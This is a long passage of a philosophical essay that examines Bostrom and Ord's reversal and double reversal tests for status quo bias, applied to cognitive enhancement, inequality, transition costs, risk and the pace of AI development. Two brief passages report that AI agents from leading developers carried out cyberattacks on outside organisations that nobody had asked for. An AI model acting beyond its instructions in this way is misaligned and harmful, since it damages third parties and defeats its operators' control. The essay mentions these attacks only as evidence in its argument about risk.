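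About 28% of respondents said they wouldn't adopt a technology that concerned health or memory, whatever the benefit. Their refusal still isn't a judgment that enhancement would be bad for the world, because Immordino and colleagues asked them what they would do themselves. Everyone was also told that the technology carried a 1% chance of side effects, whereas Bostrom and Ord stipulate a safe method. Most of those who would never adopt the technology didn't want to stop others from having it, and only about 6% of all respondents favoured a complete ban.

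### Has evolution already found the best level?

Bostrom and Ord consider four ways an objector might justify leaving intelligence at its present level. She could argue that the burdens of the transition would outweigh the benefits or that the change might turn out badly, and she could make either argument without thinking that the present level is best. The other two replies appeal to evolution and to the question of who benefits. Clarke believes that Bostrom and Ord missed a further reply, and that their wording of the test and their account of the burden of proof need revision.

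The evolutionary reply is that the present level of intelligence is a local optimum. If slightly more or less intelligence had worked better, natural selection would have favoured it, and we would have it by now. Bostrom and Ord accept this reasoning for some traits. The ratio of heart size to body size is probably close to the best value, because people with badly proportioned hearts would have left fewer descendants, so the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks the average human heart is too small.

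They don't think the reasoning works for intelligence, partly because our surroundings have changed. A taste for sugar helped people when food was scarce, but it harms them when chocolate bars are everywhere. Reading, arithmetic and long periods of abstract concentration are useful in modern life in a way they were not on the savanna. The drawbacks of intelligence have also changed. A bigger brain uses more energy, which mattered a great deal when people often went hungry, and the width of the birth canal limited the size of a newborn's head before caesarean sections were available.

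Natural selection can also miss a good design. If an improvement needs several mutations at once, and each is harmful on its own, the right combination may never have occurred among our ancestors. A genetic engineer could start from the desired result and work backwards. Finally, natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, which isn't always what makes life go well. Bostrom and Ord mention that a capacity for cruelty and plunder might have helped some of our ancestors reproduce.

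These points show that evolution doesn't guarantee the best level of intelligence. The changed surroundings and the unreliability of natural selection don't by themselves show whether a higher level would be better, since either could have left us with too much of some ability. But hunger and difficult births both limited brain size, and both are now much weaker constraints, at least in rich countries, which does suggest that a higher level would be better. Higher intelligence may have other drawbacks that nobody has identified yet, but that is a much weaker claim than saying evolution has found the best level, and there may be unknown benefits too.

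### Better for whom?

The other reply comes from person-affecting ethics, the view that we should do as much good as we can for people who exist now or who will exist whatever we decide. On this view, we have no general reason to create people simply because their lives would be very good. Choosing an embryo that will grow into a cleverer child does not benefit that child, because otherwise a different child would have been born. There may also be no reason to turn ourselves into radically different people with better lives.

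Bostrom and Ord answer that hardly anyone would think it a good idea to select embryos with genetic disorders that cause severe intellectual disability. People who hold the view must therefore have some reason to care about the abilities of future children, and they need to explain why the same reason doesn't favour higher intelligence. The reason might concern existing adults, who may want cleverer children and could benefit in old age from a younger generation that produced more wealth and discovered more cures.

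The embryo example proves slightly less than they suggest. A person might think it wrong to create someone whose life would contain great suffering, and still see no reason to prefer a slightly better life to a good one. Someone with this view could oppose selection for severe disorders while having no view about small differences in intelligence. This wouldn't help the woman much, because it would make her indifferent to modest increases or decreases in the intelligence of future people, and she thinks both would be bad.

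The reply is weaker still when the people who would become smarter are already alive. As Bostrom and Ord say, almost everyone would agree that it's foolish to lower your own intelligence, for example by eating lead paint. If losing a little intelligence would be bad for you, then either gaining a little would be good for you or you happen to have exactly the right amount now.

A more serious difficulty is that a very large enhancement might change someone so much that she became a different person, which could be bad for the person who existed before. Bostrom and Ord compare such a change with growing up, which transforms children's minds without being a misfortune for them. The comparison is more reassuring about steady improvement than about a sudden leap far beyond the adult range, because an adult has friendships and projects that a small child lacks, and the leap might leave her unable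 to care about them. A large loss of intelligence could do the same. So a person-affecting view can justify rejecting large changes in either direction for existing people without appealing to the status quo.

### When only some people get the enhancement

Much of the opposition to enhancement comes from the expectation that only the rich would get it. Immordino and colleagues found that 45% of the Americans they surveyed expected enhancement technologies to benefit mainly the wealthy and widen the gap between rich and poor, while 27% thought that everyone would have access to them.

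Bostrom and Ord apply the test to this objection by reversing the change. They ask whether it would be better if the wealthy, who would receive the treatment, suffered slight brain damage. If not, the objector has to explain why the present ability of the wealthy is at a local optimum, where either an increase or a decrease would make things worse.

Invented numbers can illustrate the challenge. Suppose a small cognitive enhancement for the wealthy would do 4 units of good, for them and for others, and 6 units of harm by increasing inequality. Its overall effect would be −2. If reversing a small change has an equal and opposite effect, making the wealthy slightly less able would lose the 4 units of good and remove the 6 units of harm, for an overall effect of +2. On these numbers, an objector who thinks the inequality outweighs the benefits should see a small decline in the cognitive ability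 of the wealthy as an improvement.

Most objectors will refuse to say so, but the reference to brain damage confuses the question, because damaging someone's brain is a serious wrong that a person could refuse to commit however good the results. A fairer question is whether the world would be better if the wealthy had always been slightly less able. A convinced egalitarian might well say yes, which would pass the test. If she says no, she needs to explain why a gain and a loss in ability would both make things worse, perhaps by arguing that a loss does more harm than an equal gain does good. That is plausible for large losses, but much less so for small ones.

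Bostrom and Ord also put two questions to anyone who would prefer no enhancement to unequal enhancement. Would the world be better without expensive AIDS treatments, given that not everyone can get them? Would it have been better in the past to teach nobody to read, because only elites had access to education? These comparisons show that unequal access isn't always a decisive objection, but it could still be one for cognitive enhancement, since a large and lasting mental advantage could give a small group far more power over everyone else than an expensive medicine does.

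In footnote 26 they admit a further limitation. Reversing the change works for the privileged, because making them better off increases inequality and making them worse off reduces it. For people in the middle, any change increases inequality. Suppose three people have welfare levels of 2, 5 and 8. The variance, a standard measure of spread that averages the squared distances from the mean, is 6. If the middle person moves to 6 or to 4, the variance rises to about 6.2. If the best-off person moves to 9, it rises to about 8.2, and if that person moves to 7, it falls to about 4.2. So someone who cares only about equality can consistently reject both changes for the middle person. She has a good explanation for why that person's current level is a local optimum, although the loss of equality in this example is small.

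Unequal access is often a better reason to widen access than to have no enhancement at all. Bostrom and Ord say that even if allowing an enhancement is better than banning it, also offering it cheaply through public health care may be better still. The American survey provides some evidence that people think this way. Respondents had the most ethical concern about the technology for memory and concentration, but they wanted less regulation of it than of the other technologies and favoured subsidising its use over taxing it. Immordino and colleagues interpret this as a worry about access.

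### Views that pass, and one that stops short

Michael Sandel's objection to enhancement can pass the test because he seems to want parents to have less control over their children than they have now. He thinks it is good for parents to be "open to the unbidden", which means accepting children as they come. Parents already influence what their children are like through their choice of partner, the timing of pregnancy, embryo screening, the mother's diet and the way they raise them.

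Passing the test this way commits Sandel to defending the claim that less influence would be an improvement, which people who share his dislike of genetic enhancement may not want to accept. His view might also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the status quo. But he doesn't have to explain why the current amount of influence would happen to be the best.

The US President's Council on Bioethics came close to asking the reversed question in *Beyond Therapy*, its report on using biotechnology for purposes other than curing disease. After describing drawbacks of much longer lives, the council asked whether people had already extended life too far and should undo some of the past century's gains. It said it would not favour doing so, but denied that the present average lifespan was ideal. Bostrom and Ord complain that the council dropped the subject after noting that average life expectancy had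 risen by thirty years but the maximum lifespan had hardly changed. They would have liked to know whether the council thought a shorter maximum would be better, the present one was exactly right, or a longer one would be good after all.

The complaint is fair, though the council didn't commit itself to a full double rejection. It had raised "some possible problems with substantially longer lifespans", which isn't the same as judging that longer lives would be worse on balance. Because it wrote of "substantially" longer lifespans, it could also have accepted that five more years would be good and still doubted the value of a hundred, and the test has less force against doubts about so large a change. But the council didn't explain its view of small changes. If the present lifespan isn't ideal, a slightly longer or slightly shorter one would be better, unless a small change in either direction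 would make no difference or make things worse. The council didn't say whether longer or shorter would be better.

### Are people sets of parameters?

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, rejects this framing. He thinks Bostrom and Ord present a false choice between believing that human nature is already at its best and endorsing cognitive enhancement. He also accuses them of reversing the burden of proof. Normally, someone who wants the public's attention has to show that a problem is real, as people who warn about global warming do. Bostrom and Ord instead ask people who won't prepare for an unknowable future to justify themselves. Nordmann likens this to creationists demanding that biologists either prove evolution absolutely or accept creationism as an equal.

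A third option is not to judge at all. Someone might think that nobody can know enough about a cognitively enhanced society to call it better or worse than ours. The argument doesn't apply to that person, who hasn't said that either change would be bad. But the woman did say that both would be bad. Her two claims together imply, surprisingly, that today's level of intelligence is the best, so it is fair to ask her for a reason. The comparison with creationism also fails, because biologists have produced a great deal of evidence for evolution, while she has yet to explain why today's level should be the best.

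Nordmann also overstates the choice that Bostrom and Ord offer. They allow that someone might reasonably oppose enhancement because of its costs or risks without thinking that human nature is at its best. Nordmann acknowledges in a footnote that they discuss such arguments and reject them, so his disagreement is partly about whether they did so too quickly. That is a good question, but it doesn't undermine the logic of the test.

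His wider complaint is that ethical attention is scarce and philosophers waste it on incredible futures. He cites Bostrom's suggestion that we should take seriously the possibility of human-level AI by 2050, which seems less incredible now that the head of Nvidia claims such AI has already arrived. But his complaint does not cover every kind of enhancement. Nordmann distinguishes technologies that would remove human limits from those that help people who still have them, such as glasses, whose effect ends when the wearer takes them off. AI assistants are much more like glasses. People already use them, so asking whether they are making us better or worse at thinking isn't idle speculation, whereas a humanity with greatly expanded minds is still a distant prospect.

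Nordmann's most interesting objection is that a human being isn't a collection of parameters that we can improve in isolation. Bostrom and Ord don't assume that intelligence is a single thing, and they suggest applying the test to separate abilities such as memory or verbal fluency. But dividing intelligence up makes Nordmann's objection stronger, because the value of one ability may depend on the level of another.

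Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a good memory needs to stay in balance with the ability to put painful memories aside. Each extra unit of either ability adds 1, and a mismatch of one unit between them subtracts 3. If the two are equal now, raising memory alone by one unit changes the total by 1 − 3 = −2, and lowering it alone by one unit changes the total by −1 − 3 = −4. Someone who rejects both changes to memory is right, and we don't need bias to explain her opinion. But raising both abilities by one unit would add 2, an improvement we would miss by looking at one parameter at a time.

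The woman could therefore use this objection to answer the test, but she would need to say which other ability would fall out of balance if people became more intelligent, and why the mismatch would do more harm than the extra intelligence did good. It isn't enough to observe that human traits depend on one another, since some of those connections might make higher intelligence more valuable. Schools raise literacy and numeracy without waiting for every other human trait to catch up, and hardly anyone who objects to enhancement thinks children should learn less.

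## Transition costs and the double reversal test

A person can reject both an increase and a decrease without thinking that the present level is the best one, if she thinks that a move in either direction would cost more than it gained. Besides America's switch to metric units, Bostrom and Ord give the example of average human height. Suppose a safe treatment would make everyone four inches taller. Tailors, architects and car makers have designed their products for people of our present heights, so much of what we own would no longer fit, and it's hard to see what anyone would gain if we all grew by the same amount. Bostrom and Ord accept that these costs could justify leaving height alone. (They don't mean the example to be realistic. Average height has been rising with better nutrition, and they see no good reason to stop it.)

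Even thinking about a change takes effort, which can be a reason to keep things as they are. Nebel always cycles from home to any given place by the same route, which may be neither the shortest nor the most pleasant, because choosing a route each time would take too much effort. That is a good reason for a cyclist but a poor one for a society deciding what to do about advanced AI, because the stakes are high enough to justify a great deal of thought.

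### A switch that costs nothing

Nebel also describes a case that separates transition costs from the merits of the outcome. Britain drives on the left, and switching to the right would mean moving signs, rebuilding junctions and causing many accidents. A "Traffic Genie" offers Parliament the switch without these problems. The genie would reverse the signs by magic, and drivers would wake up with vivid memories of driving on the right. Nobody would drive on the wrong side by mistake except people who would have done so anyway. Nebel expects many people to say that Parliament should not then prefer the left just because Britain drives on the left now. Someone who still preferred the left would need another reason, such as attachment to a tradition.

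Suppose the genie made a similar offer to the woman who opposes higher intelligence. It would rewrite every school curriculum and tax code overnight, so that people woke up cleverer in a society that already suited them. If she accepts, she was objecting to the transition. If she refuses, transition costs can't be her reason, and she still has to explain why today's level of intelligence would be the best.

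The genie is less useful for changes that affect much of a person's life. A driver loses little by gaining false memories of driving on the right. But to spare people the shock of a world without jobs, the genie would have to give them memories of whole lives without work. They could reasonably refuse, because losing their old memories would mean losing much of who they are.

### How far from the best level is it right to stay?

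As a simple model, suppose that the value of a level falls with the square of its distance from the best level. Moving to the best level from a distance *d* then gains *d*². If the transition cost is *K*, the move is worthwhile only when *d*² is greater than *K*, so a society within √*K* of the best level should stay where it is.

On a scale from 0 to 10, with the present level at 5 and a transition cost of 1, staying put is right if the best level is anywhere from 4 to 6. That range covers 2 of the 10 units, so if the best level is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, there is a 20% chance that staying put is right. (Near either end of the scale, part of the range falls outside it. Averaged over all possible present levels, the chance is 19%.) Without a transition cost, staying put would be right only if the best level were exactly 5.

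A transition cost of 1 is small compared with the 25 that a move from 5 could gain if the best level were 0 or 10, but it still justifies staying at 5 in a fifth of cases. The cost has to quadruple to double that share, so a cost of 4 justifies staying in 40% of cases.

Modest transition costs make a double rejection weaker evidence of bias, but it is still substantial evidence. In the earlier example with 200 people, half of them biased, 10% of the unbiased people rejected both changes, and a person who rejected both had a 90% chance of being biased. If transition costs raise that 10% to 20%, then 90 of the 110 people who reject both are biased, or 82%.

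Transition costs matter most when the proposed change is small. If *d* is the current distance from the best level, a step of size *s* towards that level gains *d*² − (*d* − *s*)², which is 2*ds* − *s*². Starting from 5, a step of 0.1 gains at most 0.99, even if the best level is at the far end of the scale. If any change has a transition cost of 1, someone who rejects that step in both directions is right wherever the best level lies, although rejecting small steps in both directions would be the most suspicious answer if there were no transition costs.

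This result holds only if the cost is the same however small the change, as is roughly true of converting to new units. If the cost rises in proportion to the change, at 1 for every unit moved, a tiny step is worthwhile as soon as the best level is more than about half a unit away. The cost of cutting the working week by an hour is probably closer to this, since employers wouldn't have to reorganize everything for one hour. So anyone who appeals to transition costs should say which kind they mean.

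### Costs that end and benefits that last

Bostrom and Ord agree that making people more intelligent would have transition costs. Schools might have to redesign their curricula, and some games would become too easy. Parents of ordinary ability might find it hard to raise much cleverer children. But they argue that these costs would be one-off, while the benefits would be permanent. Schools already rewrite curricula for trivial reasons, and people can easily invent new games. Bright children often have less bright parents today, and the friction this sometimes causes doesn't make anyone wish the children were less talented.

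We can add their reply to the model by treating *d*² as an annual benefit and *K* as a one-time cost. Someone who discounts future benefits by 4% a year values a permanent annual benefit at 25 times its yearly amount, so the move is worthwhile when 25*d*² is greater than *K*. If *K* is 1, the present level is worth keeping only if it is within 0.2 of the best level, which happens in 4% of cases instead of 20%.

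The reply is strong, but it doesn't settle every case, because a permanent benefit can still be too small to justify the transition cost. The benefits of metric units would also be permanent, yet Bostrom and Ord say only that it's unclear whether the United States should adopt them.

Their reply also adds everyone's costs and benefits together, which hides the possibility that one group bears the costs while another gets the benefits. A one-time cost to society may also last for the rest of a person's career. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), the economists Steven Davis and Till von Wachter studied American men who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs. In present value, the men lost an average of 1.4 years of their former earnings if unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. AI didn't cause those layoffs, but if it made a whole occupation's skills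 worthless, many workers in that occupation would have the same difficulty finding another job that paid as well.

Suppose a change costs each of 10,000 workers $100,000 and brings a million other people $200 a year each. The total cost is $1 billion and the total benefit is $200 million a year, so the change pays for itself in five years if we ignore discounting, but each worker is still $100,000 poorer. The people who gain could compensate the workers in full and be better off from the sixth year on, so the workers' losses are a better argument for compensation than for keeping things as they are.

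If nobody compensates the workers, however, a person who gives extra weight to heavy individual losses could reasonably reject both the change and an opposite change that would ruin 10,000 other people. Her concern about such losses would be a good explanation for both rejections that doesn't involve status quo bias. It would be less persuasive over a longer period, since people born after the transition would get the benefits without having lost anything.

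Nobody can weigh every transition cost against every lasting benefit exactly. Bostrom and Ord point out that people have to rely on intuition here too, and that status quo bias could lead them to exaggerate the costs. They devised the double reversal test partly to deal with this.

### The poisoned water

The double reversal test is a story in which an outside force pushes the parameter one way, people correct for it, and then the force disappears. Bostrom and Ord tell it about intelligence:

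1. A poison enters the water supply. Nobody can remove it, there is no other water, and it will cause mild brain damage in the whole population.
2. Scientists have just developed a safe and affordable gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by exactly enough to offset the damage. People take it, and average intelligence stays where it was.
3. Many years later, the poison is about to vanish from the water. People's brains will gradually recover while the therapy keeps working, so intelligence will rise above its old level unless somebody prevents it.
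4. People must decide whether to prevent the rise, for example by pouring more poison into the water or having brain surgery.

Bostrom and Ord think people should obviously take the therapy, and that it would be absurd for them to poison the water later. But if people let their intelligence rise, they end up where the therapy would have put them if there had never been any poison. Bostrom and Ord infer that if it's good to let the rise happen, it would also have been good to enhance intelligence in the first place. They call this a strong prima facie case, which stands unless someone finds a relevant difference between the two situations.

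Bostrom and Ord argue that the double reversal test addresses the usual replies together. A person who decides against poisoning the water to stop intelligence from rising has presumably already allowed for her beliefs about evolution, the burdens of adjustment and the risks. If she still thinks the rise should go ahead, she can't then cite the same considerations as decisive reasons against enhancement.

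Bostrom and Ord give a similar example about the length of healthy life. Suppose we slowed ageing to offset an environmental hazard that would otherwise shorten our lives, and the hazard then disappeared. They ask whether anyone would recommend heavy smoking to keep our lives from getting longer.

Applying the double reversal test doesn't always lead people to favour change. If average height were about to fall, we might have reason to give people growth hormone, because buildings and vehicles suit our present heights. If the cause of the fall then disappeared, we might also have reason to stop the hormone, so that people didn't end up taller than they are now.

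### Present level and default

When people talk about keeping the status quo, they may mean keeping the parameter at its present level, or they may mean leaving things to develop without intervening. Usually the two amount to the same thing, but they come apart in the poison story:

| Situation | To keep the present level | To avoid intervening |
|---|---|---|
| No poison, and a therapy is available | Refuse the therapy | Refuse the therapy |
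| The poison arrives | Take the therapy | Let intelligence fall |
| The poison is about to vanish | Prevent the rise | Let intelligence rise |

Bostrom and Ord imagine that people use cognitive enhancement to offset a poison that lowers intelligence, and that the poison is about to vanish. Someone attached to the current level of intelligence would now reverse the enhancement, while someone attached to not intervening would leave it in place and let intelligence rise. Without the poison, both would refuse enhancement, so we learn little from their refusal about whether enhancement is good. They contrast the two situations to find out how much of someone's opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias.

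The last situation still isn't neutral, because someone who dislikes intervening might refuse enhancement in an unpoisoned world and also let intelligence rise when the poison vanishes, without having any view about which level of intelligence is better. Her answers would then be inconsistent about intelligence, but the inconsistency doesn't show which one is wrong. De Brigard's reversed experience machine had a similar weakness. The poison story is somewhat better, since an attachment to the present level at least works against the reluctance to intervene.

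In footnote 24, Bostrom and Ord consider the objection that enhancing healthy people would set a precedent for further enhancement in a way that offsetting brain damage would not. They answer with a repeated version of the story, in which one poison follows another. Each time, people take a therapy to offset the damage, and their intelligence rises when the poison disappears. By the end, their intelligence is far above today's level. Bostrom and Ord challenge the critic to name a point in the series at which people should have left the damage uncorrected or prevented the rise.

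Suppose that, on the scale from 0 to 10, intelligence starts at 5, the best level is 8, and each poisoning ends with a rise of one unit. People should welcome the rises to 6, 7 and 8, and prevent the rise to 9 if they can do so easily. But anyone who dislikes intervening will let every rise happen, including the harmful ones. A long run of approvals is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. A critic can believe that the series eventually passes the best level without knowing exactly where that level is. Still, she can't plausibly object to the first rise just because a later one might go too far.

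### Are the costs really the same?

Bostrom and Ord's inference depends on the two situations having roughly the same consequences. Many of the transition costs are the same. When the poison fades and people become cleverer, schools still have to change their curricula and parents still have to cope with cleverer children. Bostrom and Ord mention that people in the poisoned world might find the therapy's effects less unsettling because they would already be used to the idea of it, but they think this difference would be much too small to matter.

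A more serious difference is that people in an unpoisoned world can keep their present level of intelligence by doing nothing, whereas once the poison is fading, they can keep it only by harming themselves. Suppose that higher intelligence would bring benefits worth 3 and that adapting to it would do harm worth 4, so that enhancement would be worth −1. Suppose also that preventing the rise in intelligence would do harm worth 2, because adding poison to the water makes some people ill. People should then let the rise happen, because that is worth −1 and preventing it is worth −2, even though they would have been right to refuse enhancement in an unpoisoned world.

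Refusing to poison the water therefore shows only that a person doesn't think the rise in intelligence is worse than the poisoning. We can fix the example by making the prevention harmless, as Nebel's genie would. Suppose people could keep their intelligence at its old level by pressing a button that hurt nobody. I doubt many people would press it, but that is less obvious than that they would refuse to poison a reservoir.

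By the time the poison fades, people have also paid for the therapy, whereas people in an unpoisoned world would still have to pay for it. Bostrom and Ord stipulate that it is affordable, which is fair in a thought experiment, but a government that had to treat a whole population would want to know the cost.

The philosopher Christian Weidemann made a broader objection in 2009. He grants that the double reversal test is sometimes useful but thinks it can confuse matters, because the practical ethical question about much human enhancement may be whether the benefits outweigh the transition costs. A story in which people have already taken the therapy for another reason may distract us from that question.

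The best reply is that the story keeps most of the costs of adapting, and that it's useful to know whether someone objects to the outcome itself, even if she also objects to the costs. An American who thinks metric units are better but too expensive to adopt now has a reason to look for a cheaper way to switch, such as replacing road signs only as they wear out, while one who thinks feet and inches are best does not. But Weidemann is right that we can't estimate what enhancement would cost from the absurdity of poisoning the water, and a government deciding whether to pay for it this year needs that estimate.

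### When the default is rapid change

In a world without the poison, average intelligence won't change much in the next few years if nobody does anything, so the present level is roughly the default. For AI the two are very different, because companies will go on building more capable systems if nobody intervenes. Keeping things roughly as they are would take a deliberate effort.

Some critics of AI development already use "status quo" to mean the course we will follow by default. Larsen, who supports a plan to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, told Axios that we are "on track for this really scary status quo" (*First look*, 2026).

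In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on technical and regulatory ways to control the pace of automated AI development. They argued that society may need more time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. One signatory, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, wrote that it is in the interest of companies and countries to "push the accelerator all the way down", even if this isn't best for humanity (quoted in The Indian Express, *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*).

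The signatories wanted the ability to slow AI development if necessary, but they didn't call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) overstated their request by reporting that they had urged the government to slow development. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

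In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and another signatory, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He believed that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend.

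Each side in the debate over slowing AI needs to say which status quo it means before it accuses the other of status quo bias. An opponent might accuse people like Amodei of this bias because a slower pace would keep the world closer to its present state for longer. But a reluctance to intervene can't explain their view, since they want to intervene against the default. Someone who opposes any slowdown could also be biased, if she favours the current pace because it's what will happen anyway.

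We can apply the ordinary reversal test to the pace of AI development. Competition among companies and countries largely determines that pace, and nobody chose it because it was good for humanity. A person who thinks both a slower and a faster pace would be bad therefore needs a reason for keeping the current one. A transition cost might be a good reason, such as the difficulty of negotiating an international agreement and checking that everyone obeys it.

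Amodei thinks a slower pace would be better, so he doesn't reject change in both directions. In his follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he supports legal speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. But he calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", citing the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. So he has to defend his belief that the best pace is somewhere between zero and today's, but he isn't claiming that today's pace is the best.

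If AI is going to transform society, people will have to adapt regardless, so transition costs are no longer a reason to keep things as they are, though they may be a reason to change more slowly. Suppose the whole transformation amounts to 10 units of change, and the disruption in any year is the square of that year's change. Doing it all in one year causes 100 units of disruption. Spreading it evenly over ten years causes 1 unit a year, or 10 in total.

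Going slowly also delays the benefits. If the finished transformation would bring benefits worth *b* a year, and they grow steadily as the change proceeds, people would receive 9.5*b* over the decade with the fast version and 5*b* with the slow one. Slowing down therefore loses 4.5*b*, and is worthwhile only if *b* is less than 20. Amodei, who hopes that AI will cure most major diseases, mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Going slowly also reduces total disruption only if sudden change is disproportionately disruptive. If ten units of change cause the same total disruption however fast they arrive, going slowly only delays the benefits.

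### A double reversal case for medical AI

Suppose that many experienced doctors are about to retire and that hospitals will diagnose patients less accurately as a result. The hospitals bring in AI systems that exactly offset the decline. Years later, medical schools have trained enough new doctors to fill the gap, so diagnosis will become more accurate than it ever was if the AI systems keep running. Hardly anyone would say that the hospitals should switch the systems off to keep accuracy at its old level. By Bostrom and Ord's reasoning, the hospitals would therefore have had good reason to bring in the AI even if no doctors had retired.

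The argument succeeds against someone who objects to more accurate diagnosis, but few people do. A critic of medical AI is more likely to object that doctors would depend on it too much, and in the story that dependence grows. The gene therapy kept intelligence at its old level, whereas the AI systems kept accuracy at its old level by greatly increasing the share of diagnoses that involve a machine. The critic could therefore regret the arrival of the AI systems from the start, or accept them only as an emergency measure.

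The case also fails if using the AI makes people depend on it. After years of relying on it, doctors may have lost the skill of diagnosing patients without it. Suppose the AI makes medicine worse by 1 unit overall, perhaps because doctors pay less attention to their patients. If switching it off would now do 3 units of harm while the doctors relearned their skills, the hospitals should keep it, even though it was worth introducing only because of the emergency. In the story of the poisoned water, by contrast, taking the therapy doesn't make people any worse at living without it.

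To remove this problem, we would have to suppose that the doctors had kept all their old skills and that the hospitals could switch the AI off for free. A critic who would still leave the AI running would struggle to explain why a fully staffed hospital shouldn't adopt it.

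## Risk, failed attempts and irreversible change

Even if a change took no money or effort to make, a person could reject it because she didn't know how it would turn out. This is the argument from risk. The woman who opposes higher intelligence could admit that a slightly cleverer population would probably be better off, and still refuse to risk what people have now.

Bostrom and Ord describe a society that can't tell which of two curves is the true one. A small rise in intelligence makes things better on one curve and worse on the other. They accept that leaving intelligence alone may be prudent if the possible gain is small and the possible loss is large.

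Bostrom and Ord deny that uncertainty is by itself a reason to keep things as they are. An uncertain change might turn out much better than expected as well as much worse, so uncertainty favours the present only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains. Suppose a change is equally likely to gain or lose 10 units of value, so that its expected value is zero. If we become less sure of the effects and think it could gain or lose 100 units, the expected value is still zero. Someone who gives gains and losses equal weight therefore needs a reason to think the losses would be larger or more likely before counting uncertainty against the change.

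People may also overestimate the losses relative to the gains. Bostrom and Ord point out that what could go wrong with enhancement may be easier to imagine vividly than what could go right. For example, a cleverer terrorist is easier to picture than a theorem that no living person can understand. They think this could combine with loss aversion to produce a particularly strong status quo bias.

An objector might answer that morality requires us to give extra weight to losses. Bostrom and Ord reply that enhancement would still be hard to oppose, even if we ignored its other benefits, because it might reduce the overall danger. A more intelligent population might protect itself better against pandemics, or notice a threat that we haven't yet understood. So the objector has to compare the total risk with and without enhancement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity faces a 10% chance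 of catastrophe this century. If enhancement cut that to 7% but added a new risk of 2%, the total would be roughly 9%, and a cautious person should favour it. If the new risk were 4%, the total would be roughly 11%, and she should oppose it. Bostrom and Ord offer no such estimates, so their reply shows only that caution might favour enhancement.

### A debate among our ancestors

To show how much people might be missing, Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, an extinct relative of ours with a much smaller brain, debating whether to raise their intelligence to the modern human level. The tribe could hardly have foreseen modern medicine, and even less literature, music or humour, because they lacked the minds to enjoy them. Bostrom and Ord conclude that uncertainty about enhancement is a strong consideration in its favour.

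But the tribe also couldn't have foreseen harms such as nuclear weapons and trench warfare. A member who voted against enhancement because it might lead to disasters they couldn't imagine would have been reasoning just as well as one who voted for it because of the delights it might bring.

The example also benefits from hindsight, because we judge the tribe's gamble as descendants of creatures for whom greater intelligence has worked out so far. If another species had become clever enough to destroy itself, none of its members would be left to cite the experience as a warning. We were bound to observe a success in our own case, so that single success is weak evidence about the odds.

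The example is still a fair warning that any list of the effects of enhancement leaves out important gains. But such a list also leaves out important losses, and the example doesn't show which are larger. Bostrom and Ord have a more specific argument for optimism, which is that intelligence helps people find new benefits and deal with problems as they arise. The tribe's descendants invented vaccines as well as bombs. Their argument is a reason to expect more from greater intelligence than from a random change, but because it is about intelligence, it wouldn't apply to a world without jobs.

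### Attempts that backfire

The argument from risk is about what might happen after the population becomes more intelligent. But an attempt to raise intelligence might fail, or even backfire and leave things worse than if nobody had tried. Clarke argues that Bostrom and Ord's wording of the test needs to be modified, and this is a good reason to modify it. The test should compare an attempt to raise the parameter with an attempt to lower it.

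Suppose an old clock loses two minutes a day, and its owner isn't good with his hands. If he opens the case, he'll probably break something. He would be wise not to try to speed the clock up or slow it down, even though he knows it would be better if it ran faster.

Suppose successfully raising intelligence would gain 2 units of value, successfully lowering it would lose 2 units, and an attempt at either has a 30% chance of backfiring and losing 10 units. The attempt to raise intelligence then has an expected value of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1.6, and the attempt to lower it has one of −0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −4.4. Someone would be right to reject both attempts, and she could do so without claiming that the present level of intelligence is a local optimum. If engineers brought the chance of backfiring below one in six, she should change her mind about the attempt to raise it.

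Clarke also wants to clarify what the objector has to prove. If the test is about attempts to change the parameter, the objector could meet the burden by showing that such attempts are more likely to make matters worse than better. The owner of the clock can do this by pointing to how his last attempt to mend a clock turned out. Bostrom and Ord's wording, which requires the objector to explain why "our position cannot be improved through changes to this parameter", sounds as if she has to defend the present level.

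The objector should show that the attempt would be worse on average, rather than that it would probably do harm, because the size of the results matters as well as their likelihood. This standard matches Bostrom and Ord's condition about expected losses and gains. An attempt with a 60% chance of losing 1 unit and a 40% chance of gaining 10 is more likely to do harm than good, but its expected value is +3.4. An attempt with a 90% chance of gaining 5 units and a 10% chance of losing 100 will probably succeed, but its expected value is −5.5. Wording the test in terms of attempts includes the chance of failure in the calculation.

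The risk of a failed attempt matters more for some methods than for others. Bostrom and Ord assume that the enhancement is medically safe, which rules out the most obvious way it could backfire. A similar assumption isn't justified for advanced AI. In 2026, AI agents belonging to leading developers attacked outside organisations that nobody had asked them to attack, so an attempt that depends on powerful AI systems staying within their instructions has a real chance of failing. The attacks are much weaker evidence about whether a world with reliable AI systems would be good.

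The possibility of backfiring also weakens the double reversal test. In the story of the poisoned water, people have lived with the gene therapy for many years by the time the poison fades, so they know it didn't backfire. A person can consistently welcome the rise in intelligence at that point and still think that, if there had been no poison, people should have refused the therapy when it was new.

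### When both sides rely on intuition

Clarke also thinks the range of circumstances in which the test is useful is "narrower than they recognize". For example, it seems unable to settle disagreements about risk that come from rival intuitions. Suppose the woman feels an attempt to enhance intelligence would probably end badly, and her brother feels it would probably go well. Neither has much evidence. If he applies the reversal test, she will say she opposes both raising and lowering intelligence because both are dangerous, and he can't refute her.

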